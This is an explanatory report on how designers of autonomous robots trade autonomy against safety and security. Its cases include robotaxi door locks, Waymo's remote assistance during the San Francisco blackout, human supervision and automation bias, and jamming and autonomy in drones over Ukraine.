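# Balancing autonomy, safety and security in autonomous robots

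## What do autonomy, safety and security mean for a robot, and how do they conflict?

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and acts in them, making at least some of its decisions without a person. Examples include drones, driverless taxis, humanoid robots in warehouses and weapons that steer themselves towards a target. Their designers have to decide how much each machine may decide alone (autonomy), how to keep it from hurting people by accident (safety), and how to keep attackers from misusing it (security). Safety and security developed as separate disciplines with their own standards and culture, as *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) points out. A measure that serves one aim often undermines another. For example, a control link, which is a radio or network connection to a supervisor, lets a person step in when the machine goes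 wrong, but an attacker can jam it by drowning out the signal or spoof it by sending a false one.

### Autonomy belongs to a function

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous places such as radioactive sites, defines an autonomous system as one that can make decisions without human intervention. It uses robot vacuum cleaners to distinguish such systems from simpler ones. An automatic cleaner follows the same path round the room every time. An adaptive one spends longer where the floor is dirtiest. An autonomous one can also decide not to clean at all if the noise would wake someone.

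That boundary is less useful when the worry is what a machine may do unsupervised. By the white paper's standard, a car lock that opens whenever a crash sensor fires is merely automatic, but no person decides at that moment whether it should open, which is what matters to the people in the car. So it is better to define autonomy as a machine making a given decision without a person, however simple the rule it follows.

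A robot can have more autonomy in some decisions than in others. An armed drone may hold its altitude and turn for home on a low battery by itself, but still wait for a person to choose the target. Scales of autonomy tend to obscure these differences. The original scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles, has ten steps. At the first, the person does everything. At the fifth, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves, an arrangement now known as a human in the loop. At the sixth, the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. This is one form of a human on the loop, where somebody watches and can intervene. At the seventh, the computer acts and then informs the person, and at the tenth, it decides everything and ignores the person.

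Road vehicles have their own scale, SAE J3016, from the engineering society SAE International, with levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a driver watches the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself under stated conditions, and a person must take over when it alerts them. A Level 4 car also handles its own fallback, meaning what it does when it can't continue as planned. It can do this only within its operational design domain, which is the places, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. A Level 5 car has no such limit.

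Tesla calls its robotaxi a Level 4 vehicle. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), a guide for police and fire crews, shows how little can be inferred from that level. The plan divides the decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Steering, braking, changing lanes | The car |
| Pulling over for a police car with lights and siren | The car |
| Avoiding a closed street | Tesla staff, who block off 1,000 feet around it for about an hour when an emergency service asks |
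| Driving on after a police stop | A Tesla representative |
| Unlocking the doors after a collision | The car |
| Unlocking the doors at a police stop, with riders aboard | A Tesla representative |
| Letting a police officer or firefighter drive the car | A Tesla representative, who first checks a badge through a camera |

Steering ranks near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the decision to drive on after a police stop ranks near the bottom. The door lock's place on the scale depends on the situation. After a collision the car unlocks itself and then opens a voice connection to a representative, which is roughly the seventh step, but at a police stop with riders aboard, a person decides whether to unlock it. J3016 rates driving features and places door locks and the choice of destination outside the driving task, so people misread the level when they take it as a description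 of the whole machine. The level also leaves out the control link. If remote staff can move and unlock one Level 4 car but cannot control another, the two cars have the same level but very different attack surfaces (all the points at which an attacker can reach or influence a system).

### Safety and security differ in intent

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by accident, fault or misjudgement. Security is protection against people who deliberately interfere with the machine or its data. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, also distinguish unintended failures from malicious attacks, and Karanikas (2018) found that earlier work also used intent as the criterion. A hazard is a condition that can lead to accidental harm, and a threat is a way an attacker could cause harm or loss. Accidents and attacks can cause the same injury.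 Haskard and Herath (2025), in *Secure Robotics*, list both malfunctions and cyberattacks as causes of physical harm from robots.

Intent changes the arithmetic. Suppose a delivery robot can fail to stop because of a brake fault, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year, or because of an independent sensor fault, with a chance of 2 in 1,000. The safety engineer adds the chances and subtracts the overlap:

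P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 0.001 + 0.002 − 0.000002 = 0.002998.

Suppose an attacker has two ways in, one that works 10% of the time and one that works 30% of the time. Kolb and colleagues explain that security analysts usually take the maximum of such values, here 30%, because an attacker picks the best route. Closing the 10% route leaves that figure unchanged, while closing the 30% route lowers it to 10%, at least until someone finds a third way in.

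*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report from a series of American workshops, judged that attackers seem to innovate faster than defenders and need to find only one of the holes that defenders have to cover. A well-maintained brake keeps roughly the failure rate established in its tests, but protection against attack decays even if nobody touches the robot, because attackers' tools and skills improve. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* concludes that installed equipment has a shorter useful life once security is considered. The habits of the two professions differ accordingly. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) describes safety work as conservative and risk-averse, and security work as faster, more strategic and often involving weighing risk against benefit.

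Security specialists protect confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody has tampered with the data or commands) and availability (the data or service is there when needed). Eavesdropping on a drone's video breaches confidentiality, spoofing its satellite position breaches integrity, and jamming its control link breaches availability. In an office the worst case is often a leak, but for a moving machine integrity and availability usually come first. Topcu and colleagues stress that sensor signals and motor commands must arrive unmodified and within strict deadlines. A correct braking command that arrives a second late may be worthless. They add that limited processing and power restrict the system's ability to defend itself, so even checking whether a command is genuine takes time.

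### Four relations between safety and security

*Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP (Boolean logic Driven Markov Processes)* (Pietre-Cambacedes and Bouissou, 2010) sets out four ways safety and security measures can relate: conditional dependency, mutual reinforcement, antagonism and independence. Later work has largely kept these categories.

Under conditional dependency, one property holds only if the other does. A drone that avoids airports by checking its satellite position is safe only while that position is correct. If an attacker spoofs the signal, the drone flies over the runway even though its software is working correctly. For this reason, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Impact of security on safety* treats attacks as another source of hazards that engineers should consider at every stage of a safety assessment. Security can also depend on safety. A warehouse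 robot whose cameras also serve as a burglar alarm stops guarding the building when an electrical fault disables them.

Safety and security sometimes reinforce each other. A simple limiter that keeps a robot arm below a safe maximum speed works whether the excessive command came from a software bug or an intruder. The white paper on hazardous environments recommends such a "governor", a component simple enough to analyse that stands between the unpredictable software and the motors. The recommendation was meant to address faults, but a limiter that an attacker cannot reprogram also limits the damage from an attack.

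Antagonism means that the requirements or the measures conflict. On 4 October 2021 a faulty update took every Facebook service offline for about six hours. Arnaboldi and Aspinall (2022), in *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties*, reconstructed the events and found that a security response had cut off remote access to the servers, so engineers who could have repaired them remotely had to go to the machines in person. The operator of a robot fleet faces the same conflict on detecting an intruder, because shutting the control link locks the intruder out but also removes the means of moving a stalled vehicle off a railway crossing. Safety engineers also like redundancy and diversity, but *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* notes that both create more work for security. For example, a second radio of a different make can keep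 a robot connected if the first one fails, but it also gives an attacker another way in.

Finally, two measures may be independent, as when padding on a delivery robot's corners softens collisions and encryption keeps its stored video private. Apparent independence needs checking, because if the encryption runs on the processor that also detects obstacles, the two tasks compete for computing time and are mildly antagonistic.

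### The robotaxi's door

Doors are the standard example of antagonism. Kolb and colleagues use one throughout their survey: locked, it traps people in a fire, and unlocked, it admits a burglar. For a car, *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) works through an analysis that considers safety alone. It starts from two hazards, a passenger who opens a door while the car is moving and a passenger who cannot open a door while the car is standing still. Write MV for "the car is moving" and DL for "the doors are locked". The hazards give two rules:

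MV ⇒ DL and ¬MV ⇒ ¬DL,

which together amount to MV ⇔ DL. The car locks its doors exactly when it moves, and therefore unlocks them at every red light. Nothing in the analysis is wrong as far as accidents go. Now bring in a threat. Let I stand for "an intruder is at the door" and add the rule I ⇒ DL. As soon as an intruder walks up to a stationary car, the rules require the doors to be both locked and unlocked.

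A better door removes part of the contradiction. If the inside handle always works and the lock blocks only the outside, riders can leave and intruders still cannot enter. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) describes such a handle in the company's two-seat robotaxi. Lifting it all the way works a mechanical release that needs no electricity. The handle does not help a rider who is unconscious or trapped, so the car also has to let a rescuer in from outside while keeping intruders out.

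After a crash, Tesla prioritises letting rescuers in over keeping robbers out. Its robotaxi unlocks every door automatically when it detects a collision, and rolls the windows down if the airbags deploy. This seems the right default, since a crash is more likely to involve an injured rider than a robber. But that holds only as long as robbers don't exploit the rule. Kolb and colleagues mention intruders who set off a fire alarm because it releases the locks, and a robber could similarly ram a robotaxi just hard enough to register as a collision. The doors of Tesla's Cybercab may fail to unlock if damage cuts the low-voltage power. According to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), the powered doors of its robotaxi keep working for about five minutes after a crash, after which a rescuer may have to break the glass and pull a handle inside.

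Tesla's car responds differently to a police stop. It lowers its front windows and calls a representative, but if riders are aboard, the doors stay locked until that person unlocks them. If the connection fails, the officer is supposed to phone Tesla's roadside line. If nobody answers, the car follows whatever rule its designers gave it. Autonomy thus shifts the decision from an operator to the designers, who have to make it in advance, without knowing who will be standing at the window. They can keep the doors locked, have them open, or have the software determine whether the stranger is a firefighter, which gives impostors an incentive to wear a uniform.

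A robotaxi that unlocked its doors whenever a rider stopped responding would mostly expose people who were asleep late at night. In TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, a commander of the emergency medical service in Austin, Texas, reported 99 calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months there and said that only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital. In the same article, a fire chief in Arizona asks for one standard procedure across all robotaxi companies, because a crew with four minutes to arrive cannot look up how each model opens. Crews need such a procedure, but a thief could learn and use it too unless it requires some proof of identity.

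A human operator does not guarantee a good outcome either. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes how a man in San Francisco attacked a Waymo with three people inside in January 2026. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them. The locked doors held, and the riders reached Waymo's support line, but staff said they would not direct the car away while somebody stood close to it. The software does not allow riders to take the wheel, so they could not drive away themselves. After about six minutes, bystanders distracted the man, he moved away, and the car drove off.

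The car stayed in place because it followed a sensible safety rule, which is not to drive when a person is in the way. Tesla relies on much the same behaviour in its plan for fire crews to "cage" a robotaxi by blocking it in on all sides, in view of its cameras. Behaviour that lets a rescuer keep the car from moving also lets an attacker do so. It is debatable whether a human driver would have done better. A taxi driver could have pulled away in San Francisco. But another rider, whose Waymo was surrounded by five men on electric bicycles in Los Angeles, told the newspaper that he felt safe inside and that a driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. These few riders' accounts establish that the conflict is real but provide little evidence of how often it occurs, and Waymo calls such attacks rare.

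### Why an army and a city weigh the same machine differently

Topcu and colleagues, whose workshops covered defence and civilian uses, found that each application has its own risks and trade-offs, and that an argument for trusting a system holds only for the surroundings and threats it assumes. For example, a wheeled supply robot in a city moves among people who never agreed to any risk. Its likely attackers are vandals and thieves, and if it stops when it loses its control link, it is mostly a nuisance to traffic. An army has to expect a trained opponent who routinely jams the link. If the robot stops, the opponent can destroy it or capture it with its maps and radio keys, and the soldiers waiting for the supplies may be worse off than if it had driven on and hit something. An army therefore has reason to let the robot drive without a link where a city would want it to stop. But if the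 army mounts a gun on the robot, the same officers may insist that a person approve every shot, under official weapon categories that have no counterpart in city traffic.

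## How much should a person decide, and what does supervision cost?

Nobody can approve everything a robot does, because a moving car or drone corrects its steering and speed many times a second. Designers therefore reserve some decisions for people and leave the rest to the machine. They usually assign each function to one or the other, as Tesla does with its robotaxi, and then limit the conditions in which the machine may decide at all. Some designs also change who decides what during a mission.

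### Dividing the decisions

At Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, the car does the driving and people advise it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the car's software sends a question to a remote assistant when its confidence is low, and it can use or reject the answer. The assistants do not watch any car continuously. This fits neither of the usual labels, human in the loop and human on the loop, because the software also decides when it needs a person, which means it does not request help when it makes a mistake with high confidence.

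A few decisions stay with people. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a special US team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped Waymo vehicle. Tesla goes further and lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph, the company told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven American companies.

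Remote driving needs a much faster connection than remote advice does. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car covers about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 4 metres at 30 mph. The companies that answered reported average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. Such delays hardly matter when a parked car is waiting for advice, but they matter a good deal if the scene changes before the answer arrives.

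The operational design domain settles other decisions in advance by keeping the robot out of situations it handles badly. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, partly because some had driven into closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven such incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. For now, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways. In the spring, after cars drove into floodwater, it tightened its weather limits as an interim measure, according to a recall notice from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Narrowing the domain is quick and doesn't require better software. But the car has to detect when it is about to leave the domain, which is easy for freeways, because they are on the map, and harder for floods.

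The division of decisions between person and robot can also change while the robot is working. A survey drone might fly to its search area on its own, let an operator choose where to look once it arrives, and take over that choice if the control link fails. Its designers have to specify what triggers each change and who may order it.

An older proposal gives a machine autonomy according to how much trust it has earned. *Securing Autonomous Systems*, a 2006 paper by Hayat, Reeve and colleagues from a British Ministry of Defence research programme, treats "decision autonomy" as authority that a supervisor delegates. It separates this from "self-capability", which is how well a machine can carry out its mission without outside help, so a drone may be able to pick a target but have no authority to do so.

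In Hayat and colleagues' scheme, a supervisor grants decision autonomy according to the machine's trustworthiness, which has three parts. Competence is the ability to do the task reliably. Benevolence is confidence that the machine has no malicious intent, which it might have if an enemy took it over. Compliance is obedience to the supervisor's controls, which makes up for gaps in competence and limits the damage from malice. Hayat and colleagues admit that nobody has a good way to measure benevolence. They recommend training and testing for competence, and limiting each machine to the information and powers its task requires, so that a compromised one can do less harm.

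Giving a robot more authority as it earns trust is sensible, and gradual road testing works in a similar way. The hard part is deciding how much authority a given level of trust should bring. The paper suggests using fuzzy logic, a method of reasoning with degrees of truth, but doesn't specify, for example, how many faultless deliveries a robot must make before it may cross a main road alone. Even 10,000 deliveries in ordinary conditions would be weak evidence of how it would perform in rare ones. The paper also acknowledges that a supervisor might reasonably trust the same robot at one moment and not at another.

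### How many robots can one person supervise?

Supervision costs people's time. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one operator can handle. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

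The 1 is the robot that has the operator's attention while the others carry on by themselves.

A hypothetical fleet of 500 delivery robots has ten operators on duty. Each robot sends a help request once every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds. Something then makes every robot send requests twenty times as often.

| | Normal day | Twenty times the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot asks | every 2 hours | every 6 minutes |
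| Requests per hour | 250 | 5,000 |
| Answers per hour from ten operators | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Fan-out of one operator | 7,200 / 30 + 1 = 241 | 360 / 30 + 1 = 13 |
| Robots that ten operators can support | 2,410 | 130 |

On a normal day the operators are busy about a fifth of the time and a robot almost never waits, so a manager might well conclude that ten operators are too many. After the surge, 5,000 requests arrive each hour and the operators answer 1,200, so the backlog grows by 3,800 an hour, or about 63 a minute.

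The queue can't grow for long, because a robot waiting for help makes no new requests. It levels off when the robots still moving generate only 1,200 requests an hour. At ten requests per robot per hour, that is 120 robots. Ten more are getting help, and the other 370 are standing in the street, each for about 18 minutes at a time. More than half the fleet is stuck within seven minutes of the surge. To prevent this, the operator needs 42 people on duty instead of ten, or robots that request help about a quarter as often.

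The weak assumption is that robots ask for help at unrelated times. This is roughly true for problems like flat tyres and badly parked lorries, so averages work well for them. But a storm, a software fault or a power cut makes the whole fleet ask for help at once.

Outsiders cannot do this calculation for a real fleet because all seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their staff step in. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars in February 2026, or 43 cars each. If every car were on the road and a request took 30 seconds, each car would have to drive without help for at least 21 minutes between requests under the formula. Public data do not show whether Waymo's cars meet that minimum comfortably or barely.

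### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But sometimes a car first sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it could go, and stood still until someone answered.

Waymo (2026) gives the fullest timeline, in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars coped. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Answers slowed down, and some cars sat at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began parking cars or calling them back to its depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

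Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car, in which the car could not proceed without outside help by the commission's definition. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve the car by hand. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the trouble at dark traffic lights.

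The 96% figure understates the trouble the city's emergency services had that evening. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. So the surge also overwhelmed the hotline, a second queue meant for handling the effects of the first. The mayor eventually called Waymo's leadership directly.

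At a hearing in January, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company disclosed the number three weeks later. In the meantime, outsiders had to guess at the cause. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* suspected that failing mobile networks had cut the cars off from their assistants, whereas Waymo blames the number of requests.

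Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the handling of the queue may have mattered as well as its length, because some robotaxis were blocking others. If car A is stuck behind car B, answering A achieves nothing until B moves, so a system that takes requests in order of arrival can waste much of its capacity. Smith adds that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than the Level 4 that Waymo claims. Stopping was a poor fallback for cars in the middle of an intersection.

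Waymo responded by having its cars ask people for help less often. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and was now adjusting them to its larger fleet. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and they get an alert when questions about dark lights suddenly increase. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the city's supervisors that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, as reported by Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

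Critics wanted better supervision and proof that it was in place. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he says regulators should now demand evidence that Waymo can handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, calls for federal rules on remote operations, including backup capacity for catastrophic failures. Both Koopman and Cummings would require extra permits for fleets above a certain size. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who led the hearing in March, wanted a workforce that can expand quickly in an emergency.

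Waymo's staff took responsibility for the poor communication with the city, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes one of them admitting that the company "did not perform well". But Waymo had written to the state regulator in January that the event raised no safety or reliability issue needing new rules.

For the specific problem of dark traffic lights, Waymo's remedy seems better than more staff. Extra assistants would sit idle nearly all year, and they could not reach the cars at all in an earthquake that also brought down the mobile network. The cars therefore need to be able to manage alone, but the critics are right that the company should have to demonstrate that they can. The checks existed because the software's confidence was sometimes low, and removing them does not raise it. To judge the change, a regulator would need to know how often assistants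 used to tell a car *not* to go.

There is some reason for concern about how the cars handle dark intersections. Police officers directed traffic by hand at some of them during the blackout, and Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, notes that officers do this during outages. The second recall of November 2026 concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled to them. Neither Hogan nor Rivers connects this fault to the blackout update, but a car that no longer requests help at a dark intersection has to interpret an officer's signals by itself.

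### Slow takeovers and misplaced trust

Fan-out measures how long an operator is busy, on the assumption that the operator will quickly make a good decision once alerted. Experiments give reason to doubt both the speed and the quality of these decisions.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton put 26 drivers in a simulator that drove itself at 70 mph and occasionally asked them to take over in non-urgent conditions. Drivers who had been watching the road typically took about 4.6 seconds, and those who had been reading took about 6.1 seconds. The slowest took more than 25 seconds, during which a real car would have travelled about 800 metres. People react faster in an emergency, but they can take the wheel before they understand the traffic. A remote assistant knows even less about the traffic at first, having just been looking at another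 car in another city.

Supervisors who do respond in time may simply agree with the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion over other evidence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers act as armed-drone operators. The volunteers briefly saw aerial pictures marked as friend or foe, then had to identify one of them from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, which was actually random. When it disagreed with the volunteers, they changed their minds about two times in three, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The volunteers were not soldiers, and no lives were at stake. The task was also hard to do from memory, so they had reason to welcome a second opinion.

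Training doesn't reliably stop people from trusting faulty automated advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course in using AI. All of them could consult a chatbot's advice on six written cases, but for one group the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the other. Diagnosing written cases is very different from supervising a robot, but these doctors had more time than most robot operators would, and were used to checking as part of their profession.

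Robots can also rely too heavily on people. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car correctly stopped and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers on the spot did no better. But without the assistant's answer, the car might have stayed where it was. Every company in the Markey report claimed that its cars could reject bad advice, but that ability did not prevent the error here.

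The best-known military cases involve the Patriot, an American air defence system that can classify an approaching object and recommend or carry out an attack on it. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to Kuwait when a Patriot battery mistook it for a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

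In the Tornado case, a person did make the decision, but the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to make it. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew knew little about the other aircraft in the area, and the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. This left the crew with little information besides the computer's label. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot operations had been largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software.

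The Board also put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1, which makes such trust dangerous even when the software is good. If the system recognised every real missile and mistook only one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, four of every five alarms would still be false. A supervisor can help only if they have information the machine lacks, perhaps from a flight schedule or a call to headquarters, and enough time to use it.

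### When a person improves the decision

The same logic applies to a robotaxi. Let *p* be the chance that the machine's decision is wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the supervisor corrects, and *h* the chance that the supervisor overturns a decision that was right. Without supervision the error rate is *p*. With it, the rate is

*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*h*,

so the supervisor reduces errors only if *pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*. Take a machine that is wrong 1% of the time and a person who catches 70% of its mistakes. If that person wrongly overturns more than about 0.7% of its correct decisions, supervision makes matters worse. The assistant in Austin made exactly this kind of error. But if the machine refers only its hardest cases, where it is wrong 20% of the time, the same person can overturn up to 17.5% of its correct decisions and still be worth having.

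This favours a machine that asks rarely and well. It is also a reason not to require human approval merely because it sounds safer. However, the formula treats all errors as equally bad. If acting when the machine should wait is far worse than waiting when it should act, as is usually the case with weapons, a supervisor whose mistakes are mostly unnecessary refusals may be worth having even if the total number of errors rises.

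People are most clearly useful after something has gone wrong, when there is less hurry and the problem is often one the designers never considered. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo braked but struck a student in the road, causing minor injuries. No remote assistant could have prevented the collision in the time available, but the NTSB reports that an assistant called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

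The argument about responsibility is harder to assess. Many people want a human to answer for a serious decision, above all a decision to kill, and software cannot be punished or feel ashamed. But a person who has one minute to decide and only the machine's own label to go on has little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An organisation can fairly hold an operator responsible only if it provides enough time, independent information and a real chance to refuse. It also needs records of how often operators intervene and with what result, which is the information the robotaxi companies would not give the senator.

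A person's remaining advantage is context, and the blackout suggests how to use it with less work. A large part of the city had no power that evening, but Waymo's assistants had to apply that fact one intersection at a time, while hundreds of cars sent much the same request. Marking the whole region as blacked out lets one person make the decision once, with time to check it against reports from the utility and the city. But a mistake or an intruder's false instruction would then affect every car in the region.

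## Does more independence make a robot harder or easier to attack?

An intruder would normally send a false instruction over the control link. A robot that makes its own decisions needs fewer instructions, which protects it from attacks on the link. This matters most in Ukraine, where both armies constantly jam each other's drones. But an independent robot relies more on its sensors, software and the data it carries, which attackers can also attack.

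### Attacks on the link

Whether jamming succeeds depends on distance as well as power, because in open air the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. For a drone that is *d*₁ from its pilot and *d*₂ from a jammer,

jamming signal / control signal = (jammer's power / pilot's power) × (*d*₁ / *d*₂)².

Suppose a drone's target is 10 km from the pilot, and a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter is beside the target. When the drone has flown 2 km, the jamming it receives is only 1/16 as strong as the pilot's signal, but at 9 km it is 81 times as strong. Better antennas and frequency-hopping radios change these numbers, but the drone still tends to lose contact with its pilot on the last stretch, when the pilot needs to aim.

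Attackers can still mislead a robot that navigates without a person by spoofing its satellite signals. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint signals from space, and false signals give it a false position. In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this on a small helicopter drone in New Mexico. The drone was hovering on autopilot when false signals indicated that it was rising. The autopilot made it descend, and a safety pilot had to intervene over the radio control link to prevent a crash.

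In a hijacking, the robot accepts an attacker's commands as genuine. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known case, in which hackers remotely took over a Jeep Cherokee in 2015 while someone was driving it. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep couldn't drive itself, so attackers can hijack a vehicle that isn't autonomous if it has a computer that can control the steering and brakes.

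Encryption and authentication (proof of who sent a command) make hijacking much harder, and some military satellite signals have similar protection against spoofing. These protections do little against jamming, because a jammer doesn't need to send a valid message. The two remaining remedies are a link that is harder to jam and a drone that can do more without a link.

### Drones over Ukraine

Most drones in Ukraine still need a continuous link to an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that one strike by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, takes a crew of three to six. The crew includes the pilot, someone who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to strike. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, the drone usually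 falls or drifts off course.

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in *Meatgrinder* (2023) that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to Russian electronic warfare. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), they estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones fail to reach their target. That figure covers every cause, including bad weather, faulty parts and inexperienced pilots, and nobody has published a reliable figure for jamming alone.

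Software can take over from the link to the pilot at several stages of a flight. On-board navigation compares camera images with stored pictures of the ground, so the drone can find its way without satellites. Terminal guidance steers the drone near the end of the flight, after the pilot has marked a target on the screen, and keeps it on course if the pilot then loses the video. Target recognition picks out vehicles or other objects in the video. It can suggest targets to a pilot, or choose one and start the attack.

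These functions take very different amounts of control away from people. With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target but loses the chance to call off the attack in the last few seconds. Jamming is strongest in those seconds, so giving up a little control makes the drone much more secure. A drone that searches for its own targets is better protected throughout the flight, but nobody checks its choice of target.

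CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian drones as partly autonomous, with people still central to decisions to attack. Its author, Kateryna Bondar, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These are rough battlefield figures and not the result of a controlled trial. If each drone succeeds with chance *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* drones succeeds is

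1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A commander needs 15 drones for a 90% chance of a hit when *p* is 15%, but only two when *p* is 75%. The real difference may be larger, because one jammer affects every piloted drone that flies past it, so the failures aren't independent.

A third option, which both armies now use, is to control a drone through a glass fibre that it unwinds behind it. The fibre carries commands and video, so the drone needs neither radio nor autonomy. Radio jamming has no effect on it, and the pilot sees a clear picture and can abort until the moment of impact. But the spool uses weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries, and the fibre can snag or snap. It also limits the range, commonly to 10 to 20 km, though some spools are longer. A strand left across a field can lead the enemy back to the crew. Where these limits are acceptable, the link is protected and a person still makes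 the decision, so it is hard to argue that jamming leaves armies no choice but autonomous weapons.

### What Russian drones decide

The V2U is a Russian attack drone that carries a 3 kg warhead. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, HUR, published a technical description of it in June 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The drone's processor is an American Nvidia Jetson Orin inside a Chinese minicomputer. *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* quotes HUR's finding that the drone has only one satellite navigation module, probably because Ukrainian jamming had made satellite navigation unreliable. The drone instead navigates by comparing live camera images with photographs of the terrain (Kohanets, *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*).

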